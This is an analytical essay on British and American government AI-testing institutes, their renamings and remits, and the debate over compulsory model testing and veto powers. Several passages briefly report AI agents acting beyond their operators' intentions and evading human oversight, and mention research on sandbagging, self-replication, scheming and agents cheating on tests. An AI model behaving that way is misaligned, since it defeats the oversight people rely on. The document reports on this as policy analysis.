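Both institutes take their direction from whoever is in office, so an election can change which risks they look for and how they describe them. Britain has had three prime ministers since UK AISI started work in November 2023, and the United States has had two presidents. British ministers have renamed their institute once, and the US Commerce Department has renamed its own twice. Official descriptions of the institutes' purpose have changed considerably in that time, but their testing has changed less.

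### Sunak's institute and Labour's promise

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in October 2023, a few days before the summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of a taskforce his government had set up earlier that year with £100 million. Its original remit was to test new models for risks ranging from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to the remote possibility that people would lose control of AI altogether. It would also do basic research on safety and share what it learned with other governments, companies and the public.

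The government said from the start that the institute was not a regulator. Sunak thought it was too early for new laws because officials did not yet understand the technology well enough to write sensible ones. The institute was meant to give them that understanding by studying the models.

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election went further and promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Labour won, and in that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, the new government said more cautiously that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The promised rules had not become law by December 2026.

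The change of government had little visible effect on the institute's work. It kept testing models with developers' agreement, and in Labour's first six months in office it published both of its joint tests with the US institute.

### "Safety" becomes "security"

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the institute's new name on 14 February 2025, during the Munich Security Conference. The announcement emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the department responsible for policing. The announcement also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

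Kyle said at the same time that the institute's work would not change. He was mostly right about the tests, although the institute did drop bias, which was part of its founding remit. It had done some early work on the subject, including examples of racial stereotypes in AI-generated pictures. But the model tests it published in 2024 dealt mainly with biology, chemistry, hacking, models' ability to act on their own, and safeguards. The renaming therefore ended a small line of research and confirmed an existing emphasis, though the criminal misuse team was new.

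Adam Beaumont, the institute's director at the end of that year, described the result as a "clearer, more focused remit". But some of the achievements he listed fit poorly with a remit limited to weapons and crime. The institute had published a study in *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants, of how AI persuades people, and had built a benchmark for early signs that a model could copy itself. It was also starting research with Google DeepMind on how AI affects users' emotions and social lives, and how it affects economic activity. The persuasion study may have begun before the renaming, but the partnership with Google DeepMind dates from late 2025. So the institute still studied AI's effects on society after February 2025, though bias was not a priority.

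Many observers suspected that Britain chose the new name to please Washington. The timing makes this plausible. Three days before Kyle's announcement, US Vice-President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future, and both countries had declined to sign the summit's declaration. Kyle said the change was meant to protect the public and support economic growth, and no published document shows that American pressure decided the matter.

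### The British government in late 2026

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, raised the political status of AI. He moved the institute to the centre of government and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in cabinet.

In September, the minister told Parliament that the institute's purpose was to understand the abilities and risks of the most advanced systems, work with developers "to strengthen security and alignment before models are released", and give government independent evidence for its policies (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). Kyle had not listed alignment among the dangers he used to explain the new name.

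This was a return to one of Sunak's original concerns. It came in response to a series of incidents over the summer, including the institute's own, in which AI agents did things their operators had not intended. In October the Cabinet Office announced that ministers would consider how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. They would also explore whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules could better protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight. The bill covers the security of essential services, so such changes alone would not require developers to submit models for testing.

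By the end of November, Prime Minister Burnham was himself arguing that countries must urgently agree on the principle that humans always retain control over AI systems. He told this to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, as the Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

Ministers' emphasis moved from loss of control to weapons and crime and then partly back again, while the institute's researchers worked on all of them. In July 2025, five months after the renaming and before ministers returned to the subject of loss of control, the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research with outside partners. Its work that year on self-replication and sandbagging also concerned models that might act against people's intentions.

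Narayan told Parliament that the government had committed £115 million from its defence investment plan to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build the capacity to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He did not say what share, if any, UK AISI would receive. The following month, the Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute itself.

The government's position on new law is less definite. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". This could cover more subjects than the manifesto did, but it is a weaker commitment because the manifesto already treated binding rules for the leading developers as necessary.

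Narayan also compared the present with 1833, when Britain created its first factory inspectors. He said Parliament's earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. The comparison is a good argument for employing experts, as UK AISI does, but the institute lacks the 1833 inspectors' powers to enter a mill and enforce the law there.

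More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, which usually means AI that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. It needs AI companies to cooperate with its tests, but the evidence from those tests could be used to justify regulating those companies.

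### The American institute under Biden

The American institute also began in the week of the Bletchley summit. Joe Biden had just signed Executive Order 14110, whose first principle was that AI must be safe and secure. This would require "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations", according to the text on govinfo, the US government's document archive. The Commerce Department set up US AISI at NIST, which was a natural place for such work.

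Like its British counterpart, US AISI started with a broad remit. The department wanted it to develop standards for safety, security and testing, and ways to authenticate AI-generated content. The institute's May 2024 strategy covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. It also aimed to build an international network of similar institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November.

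Biden narrowed the testing part of this brief before he left office. His national security memorandum of October 2024 gave the institute its unclassified testing role and listed cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", meaning a model's ability to act by itself. So the focus on national security predates Donald Trump's return to the White House, although people often credit or blame him for it.

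### Five uncertain months in 2025

In January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed a new one. It required senior advisers to immediately review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to prepare an action plan (Federal Register (2025)). The new order put much of US AISI's work under review but did not abolish the institute.

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. The administration left the institute out of its delegation to the Paris summit, and the institute narrowly avoided major cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team. In March, *Wired* reported that NIST had removed references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with the institute's outside research partners, and had instead asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias".

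In May 2025, officials had not yet decided to drop the word "safety" from the US institute's name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that month that the institute would take the new name within days. A source who had seen an early draft of the announcement said it left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged, including its international work.

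On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that US AISI would be renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* explained the change in terms of economic growth and security. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". His complaint was misleading as a description of US AISI, which had no power to regulate or censor anyone.

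### The mission statements compared

| Subject | US AISI, 2023 to 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Help to harness and secure commercial AI systems |
| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Work with developers | Voluntary tests before and after release | Voluntary agreements and unclassified tests |
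| Foreign models | No separate task | Compare them with American ones; look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other governments | Build a network of similar institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |
| Standards | Guidelines for safe development and testing | Voluntary standards, and American "dominance" of international ones |

CAISI's central tasks, serving as the main contact for industry and leading unclassified tests under voluntary agreements, came largely from Biden's memorandum. CAISI's three examples of risks are the first three on Biden's list, in the same order, but omit the fourth, system autonomy.

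That omission may be connected with the word "demonstrable". Lutnick's department did not define it, but the natural reading is that CAISI should concentrate on dangers that testers can show in an experiment rather than more speculative ones. In 2025 many people would have called loss of control speculative. The phrase "such as" leaves CAISI free to study other risks, and after the incidents of summer 2026 it would be hard to argue that unauthorised behaviour by AI agents cannot be demonstrated.

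The duty to assess foreign models was new as a separate task, and it has shaped CAISI's published assessments, nearly all of which have been of Chinese models. The department also asked CAISI to resist foreign regulation, which put it on one side of a trade dispute and gave it some reason to avoid publishing findings that would support other countries' rules. There is no public evidence that this has changed a test result.

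The June 2025 statement also does not mention testing before release, which Biden had specifically requested in his memorandum. But the practice survived, since accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published that September describe CAISI staff working with early access to the companies' systems.

### The Action Plan of July 2025

Trump's AI Action Plan, published seven weeks after CAISI got its name, set out the centre's work more clearly. It gave CAISI a broader range of national-security risks to evaluate than Lutnick had, including radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as well as chemical and biological ones. It called on agencies, including CAISI, to recruit leading AI researchers. It also supported research into how AI systems work internally and how to control them, which is close to what many researchers call AI safety.

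The plan also changed the advice that NIST gives to industry. It told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Britain's Labour government had dropped bias from its own institute's priorities five months earlier, but that decision was about how the institute's researchers should spend their time.

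### New directors and new agreements in 2026

In spring 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director of CAISI, but he left after four days. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, said the Washington Post had reported that the White House asked Burns to resign after it realised he had worked at Anthropic. The Pentagon and Anthropic were already in open conflict over military uses of the company's models.

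Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, came from the research nonprofit MITRE and had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term, according to MeriTalk. He was a conventional choice for a scientific agency, and his appointment does not suggest that the White House wanted the testing to stop.

Fall resigned in July, about three months after being appointed. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason and promised to announce a new director within weeks. The director of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

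Between these departures, the administration changed its public attitude to testing. On 4 May, the press reported that it was considering government clearance for new models. The next day, four weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for fast innovation without guardrails.

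The new agreements raised the number of major developers with announced CAISI partnerships from two to five. They also restored pre-release testing to an official description of the centre's work.

Mythos Preview's hacking ability was probably an important cause. But companies and governments rarely negotiate such agreements in four weeks, so some discussions may well have begun earlier.

Priorities changed more at the White House than at CAISI. The centre must have done most of its 40 or more evaluations while the administration was still talking mainly about innovation. The White House's new interest had limits, since Executive Order 14409 kept early review voluntary and gave CAISI no part in deciding which models it covers.

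### "Super intelligence" and the second renaming

The next change of name, which was unrelated to testing, came on 29 September 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14434. The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced it under the title "Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence".

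Trump had raised the idea of renaming AI at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order cites no other consultation. The official reason for the change is that today's systems do much more than imitate human intelligence. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), saw an effort "to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein in its development", which is compatible with the official reason.

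The order defines superintelligence by adopting federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence, so it creates no new legal category. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the definition, which covers any machine-based system that pursues goals set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect its surroundings. An ordinary spam filter could qualify. In the technology industry, superintelligence means something far beyond any current product, and the British politicians who want to ban it use the word in that sense. The term "SI" in a CAISSI document therefore does not imply that a system is superhuman.

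The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. It gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a definition for Congress and advise on whether it should replace the one in the statute. In early December, Giella still gave the statutory definition as the one in force.

Agencies have applied the order unevenly. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects from its science office had "AI" in their descriptions. NASA added the term to an explainer from May 2024, now called *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024). NIST edited its main page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after Trump signed the order. The testing centre became CAISSI that autumn.

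The centre's tasks did not change with its name. NIST lists the same six tasks as the Commerce Department did in June 2025, in the same order and almost the same words. Besides the replacement of "AI" with "SI", the main difference is that two references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory now read "NIST staff". That might reflect an internal reorganisation, but it doesn't change the centre's duties. The list still uses "Department of Defense", which the administration has renamed the Department of War, so the edit seems to have been limited to a few terms.

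### Did either government abandon safety?

One account of these changes is that both governments, particularly the American one, gave up on safety and kept institutes that served industry and national security. The other is that the important testing continued and only the labels changed. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, took the second view in June 2025, welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He was responding to that day's announcement, before CAISI had published anything, and there is now more than a year of evidence.

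UK AISI has grown to more than 100 technical staff, which suggests that the government has not abandoned it. CAISI does not publish a headcount, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has more testers than US AISI had. Turnover among its leaders is the best evidence that CAISI has become weaker. It lost two directors within about three months, and in the autumn the administration was reportedly planning to move three more of its senior officials to the White House. A centre without a permanent director is in a poor position to defend its budget or its right to publish. But CAISI can still run tests. It finished its joint assessment of Kimi K3 in the month that Fall resigned and published another report in September.

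**Budgets.** British spending supports the second account. The institute has £66 million a year and is due to receive more. The American figures don't show whether CAISI gained or lost money, because there is no published budget for the centre. Even under Biden, Congress allowed NIST to spend at most $10 million on establishing US AISI in the 2024 budget year, much less than the British institute receives. In 2025, Axios suggested that money for NIST would reveal more about the administration's priorities than a name would, and noted that Trump had proposed to cut the agency. MacKenzie pointed out that the same administration proposed to maintain funding for AI research. The two proposals are compatible, since an agency can protect one programme while it shrinks, but Congress decides what NIST receives.

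In Britain, the published tests cover largely the same subjects as before the renaming, and the reports have become more detailed. In the United States, the methods and main subjects continued, but the published tests moved from unreleased American models to Chinese models already in use. The US centre has also continued general research on testing, most of which would have fitted the Biden administration's priorities. It has asked for comments on how to deploy AI agents securely, studied how agents cheat on tests, and helped with draft guidance on measurement.

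CAISI tests American models mostly in private, so its published work doesn't show how much effort it puts into testing them. The evidence that it still tests them comes from the companies. OpenAI, for example, reported that CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent after Lutnick had taken "safety" out of CAISI's name.

How well each account fits depends on whether "safety" includes fairness and individual rights. If it does, the American government abandoned part of it, and the British institute stopped treating bias as a priority. Both governments have continued to examine whether models could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and by late 2026 both were giving that work more political attention than in 2024.

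The two countries now differ most on a third meaning, keeping control of systems that act on their own. Burnham has made it the main theme of British policy, and UK AISI has researchers working on it. In the United States, Biden's October 2024 list of subjects for testing included it, but the list CAISI received in June 2025 did not. The list NIST now publishes for CAISI still omits it, although Trump said in December 2026 that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that."

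## The case for and against compulsory testing

A law on testing could give a government four powers: to make developers submit their models, to publish the results, to delay a release while testers work, and to forbid the release. Lawmakers can adopt some without the others, and requiring developers to submit a model is a much smaller step than allowing a veto. None of the main bills and laws gives an evaluator a veto. Those that allow a model to be stopped give that power to a cabinet member, a judge or the European Commission.

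### The power to require submission

The clearest proposal for compulsory testing is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the department would have to start standardised tests, some of them classified, within 90 days of enactment. The tests would cover dangers including loss of control, "scheming behavior" and foreign adversaries' use of a model as a weapon. A company that deployed such a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

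The bill would require the company to take part in the tests, but it would not by itself prevent a release, even if the department found that the model gave real help with a weapon. The energy secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, so the tests could lead to stronger rules later.

The main bill before Congress in autumn 2026 was the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July. It relies on private evaluators. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer, each with the duties of the tiers below it:

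- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it by the day of release, and must report serious safety incidents.
- A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit.
- A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, must also retain an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department.

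The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* points out that a large developer's auditor checks only whether the company followed the framework it chose. A very large developer's evaluator, by contrast, judges whether the company's safety practices are good enough.

That evaluator could see unredacted records and question staff, and would report at least every six months. The Commerce official in charge could order an extra assessment after a major change to a model. But the bill does not tie the reports to releases, so a company could launch a model between reports. In this respect the bill offers less than a good voluntary test before release.

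A company would also have some freedom to reject the evaluator's advice. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, it would have 14 days to describe its response to a critical assessment, and the evaluator would then have seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. The bill would penalize a company for refusing access or failing to reply, but the section on evaluators sets no penalty for ignoring their recommendations. A company could still be fined up to $1 million a day if it released a model more dangerous than its own framework allowed. This would make some of the companies' existing promises enforceable, but it would also give them a reason to promise less. The Commerce Department could limit that by setting minimum requirements for frameworks.

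The evaluator judges a model by whether its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard could allow a great deal of risk. If officials simply compared expected values, a model with $20 billion in benefits would pass even with a 5% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, because the expected loss would be $5 billion. Many of the people exposed to that disaster might get little of the benefit.

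CAISI had a much larger role in the June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. That draft would have written the centre into law, authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, and had it license the evaluators, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section*. The FRONTIER Act would instead have a new under secretary of commerce license them. A LessWrong forum post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticises how little the bill does to set up the office that would run the system.

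### The power to publish

The FRONTIER Act would require a very large developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each assessment within 30 days of receiving it. The developer could remove trade secrets and material that might endanger public safety or national security, but it would have to describe and justify each redaction. Officials could challenge redactions they thought too broad. The public would get regular outside assessments of the leading American developers, which CAISI does not currently provide. But the reports would cover a company's overall safety practices and might contain few test scores for a particular model.

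### The power to delay or forbid

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones would be crimes.

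The word "imminent" may restrict the secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Under this wording, the risk must exist now, but an attack need not be close. A model on sale that could help a novice build a weapon might therefore count as an imminent risk before anyone had tried to build one, although a court might read the clause more narrowly.

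An evaluator who found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could decline to act on a referral, or could act without one. The bill requires a technical assessment only if the secretary has published relevant methods. After an order, the developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

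Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

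The two bills have similar thresholds for harm. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act keeps the model off the market while the parties argue, whereas Anthropic's draft leaves it available until the judge rules. Leaving it available might mean some days of added risk if the model is closed, but an order that came after the release of an open-weight model would be nearly useless.

The evaluators would be weaker too. They would register with the Commerce Department, but Hashim reports that they could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) notes that developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators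 would still have a reason to be lenient, since a developer might not rehire a strict one the next year. Developers would also choose their evaluators under the FRONTIER Act, but the problem would be milder because they would choose from a licensed pool.

Anthropic defended the draft as reflecting the policy framework it had published in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compared that framework to aviation regulation, in which the government can block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests. OpenAI's framework, published eight days earlier, did not allow an evaluator to block a deployment. Anthropic's draft keeps a power to block but makes it much harder to use than the aviation comparison suggests.

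### Where the American bills stand

None of these bills has become law. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it was still pending in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. *No AI regulation until next year* (Mark, 2026) reports that the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, would not commit to a date for a vote and said it might not come until 2027. The House then left Washington until after the November elections (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI, the House went home early*).

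*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. A few senators can usually stop a fast-track attempt, so this is weak evidence about how a full vote would go.

Anthropic's draft has less standing than either bill because it is a company's proposal to lawmakers. After criticism from safety advocates, the company promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

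Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill to create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, lapsed in the same way. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Donald Trump would still have to sign a bill, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto.

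### The British position

Labour has still not passed the law it promised in 2024, and the government's October 2026 plans did not commit ministers to one (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs with a Labour majority, called for much more. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identified ten gaps in British law. For example, the law provides no right of access to models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, no duty to provide safety evidence before release, and no power to halt deployment. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as those of open-weight models. It argued that government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept.

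Less than three weeks later, on 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law requiring independent tests. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he told the BBC a British law could restrict access to technology developed overseas. According to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026), he said such a law was "not something any one country could pass". The government has moved from promising binding rules to arguing against Britain adopting this one alone. Reynolds and the committee may be closer on international action, since the committee is taking evidence on a global convention that Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

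### Laws that already bind developers

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest towards compulsory testing. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, which neither UK AISI nor CAISI can do. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and the experts can only advise.

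California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework. By the time they release a new model, they must also report on it, including how far they used outside evaluators, though they don't have to use any. They must send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

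New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 with similar duties and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Even under that ban, the developer would have judged the risk first, and the state would have had to challenge that judgement afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

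| Law or proposal | Must developers let outsiders test? | Who could stop a model? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the Commission demands it | The Commission, without prior approval of releases | In force |
| California's SB 53 | No | Nobody | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Nobody | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, the Energy Department | Nobody, once the company has taken part | Not passed |
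| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if "very large" | The commerce secretary | Not passed |
| Anthropic's draft | Yes, private evaluators | A federal court | Under revision |
| British committee's proposals | Yes | The government | Recommendations only |

The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Obernolte's office (2026) presents this as a way to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations". Anthropic's draft would also override these laws, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim worries that Congress might then take years to update a federal law while the states could do nothing. This concern applies more to Anthropic's draft, which gives officials no power to tighten the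 rules, than to the FRONTIER Act, which gives them some.

### The case for voluntary testing

Reynolds's argument about access is serious for a country with few leading developers of its own. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation, and Britain is a smaller market. The best reply is that a voluntary system does not secure access either. UK AISI did not test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although Britain had no testing law. Developers are also much less likely to leave a market over a test they already allow than over a veto that might cost them months of sales. Reynolds's argument is therefore stronger against a British veto than against a duty to submit models for testing. A British veto would also protect Britain less than an American one, because a criminal abroad could use a banned model to attack British networks.

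Voluntary arrangements can also start faster and change more easily. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act on 1 March 2027, the rules for licensing evaluators would be due in late August. Very large developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an evaluator, so some might not have one until the second half of 2028. UK AISI can agree a new kind of test with a company in much less time. But lawmakers could keep most of this flexibility by passing a short law that requires developers to give access to their models and lets the institutes continue to design the tests.

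Compulsory testing could also make companies less candid with the institutes. Companies now share a good deal of information that they do not have to. If a finding could lead to a fine, lawyers might handle each exchange and engineers might volunteer less. Supporters of a law can answer that a legal minimum does not prevent closer cooperation, since bank supervisors rely on both compulsory reports and informal conversations. This is a good answer if the law only requires companies to submit models for testing. It is weaker if officials can also block a release, because a company then has much more to lose by being candid.

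The tests are immature, which is a reason not to attach automatic consequences to a score, but a weak reason to let companies refuse testing. Governments can require developers to submit their models without first agreeing on what counts as "too dangerous", and results from every leading developer would help researchers work out where to set that threshold.

In Washington, competition with China matters to both sides. Trahan promised that the FRONTIER Act would protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive." Opponents of compulsory tests fear that any delay helps Chinese developers, who would not face the same rules at home. A two-week wait would use up roughly a tenth of the four-to-seven-month lead that closed models have over open-weight ones on cyber tasks, and less if testing overlapped with the company's own preparations. A six-month review could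 use up the whole lead.

### The case for a duty to submit without a veto

The British committee gave the basic reason for a legal duty, which is that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release or the disclosure of incidents. A duty would also be fairer, because at present a company that cooperates fully risks embarrassing findings while a competitor can decline. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would apply the same duty to every developer above its threshold.

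A duty to submit also limits the damage from a mistaken test. If testers wrongly report a danger, the developer can explain the error and release the model. If the warning is correct, officials can tell hospitals, banks and software companies to prepare, or use another legal power against the model. These are considerable benefits for a rule that might take up a few weeks of a developer's staff time.

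Supporters of a veto reply that a warning is not enough when a company has decided to ignore it. The committee also noted that cooperation does not guarantee action when a public body and a company assess a model differently. Publishing a serious finding would put pressure on the company, but attackers could also learn from it which model to use. For the most dangerous results, the government might therefore be unable to stop the release or to shame the developer safely.

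Opponents of regulation raise a different objection, that a duty to submit models for testing may soon expand. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill gives this some support because it requires a plan for permanent oversight. But Congress would have to pass a second law to enact that plan, and by then it would have evidence from the tests.

### The case for a veto

The argument for a veto is strongest where a company gets most of the gain from a release and other people bear most of the harm. A developer earns revenue from a new model at once, while an outbreak or power grid attack that the model helped cause would mainly hurt people who had never used it. The threat of lawsuits only partly corrects this imbalance, because a large disaster could cost more than the company is worth. A veto would also help a cautious company that fears delaying a release would lose it customers to competitors that don't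 wait.

Quite different groups have supported such a power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw a licence. Anthropic's June framework and the British committee's report both include a power to stop deployment. Florida is seeking a similar result in court and, according to Lau and colleagues, wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

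One objection to compulsory testing is that a government might use the power for other purposes. Hashim describes Anthropic's draft as the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch", and the export controls of June 2026 show why a developer might want a judge to decide first. To guard against misuse, the FRONTIER Act would require written reasons for orders, put time limits on them and let the developer challenge them. It would also make section 8 the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might prevent a repeat of the June controls if officials cited such a risk, but probably not if they relied on another ground, such as foreign military intelligence.

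These checks would help most against a weak or dishonest order and less against informal pressure, since a company that depends on government goodwill may give in before the government issues an order. Anthropic's draft would protect a developer better in court but would not solve the problem of informal pressure either.

Another objection is that officials would be too cautious. They would be blamed if a model they approved contributed to a disaster, but few people would notice the benefits lost by delaying a model for six months. One response is to restrict the veto to extreme harms and make each order expire, as the FRONTIER Act does. A narrow veto would miss more dangerous models than a broad one, so lawmakers have to weigh that risk against the risk of delaying safe models.

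### How far the comparison with medicines holds

The history of American medicines law is a useful guide because the law required safety evidence before it required government approval. In 1937 a drug called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and no law had required the manufacturer to test it for safety. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit safety evidence before selling a new drug. They could start selling after 60 days unless officials objected. Congress did not require the government's explicit approval, or proof that a drug worked, until 1962.

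Like a drug company, an AI developer knows its product better than the public does, has a financial interest in a good result, and can pay for much of the testing. The case for control is stronger for AI in one respect, because a patient usually accepts a drug's side effects in return for a possible benefit, while the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack did not agree to the risk.

The case for compulsory testing is weaker if reviews are slow. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to review a standard application for a new drug in about ten months, after a two-month filing period. If testing a closed model took that long, and open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind on hacking, a comparable open-weight model would probably be free to download before the review ended. The delay could still give defenders time to repair their systems, but blocking the closed model after the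 open-weight one was available would mostly affect law-abiding customers.

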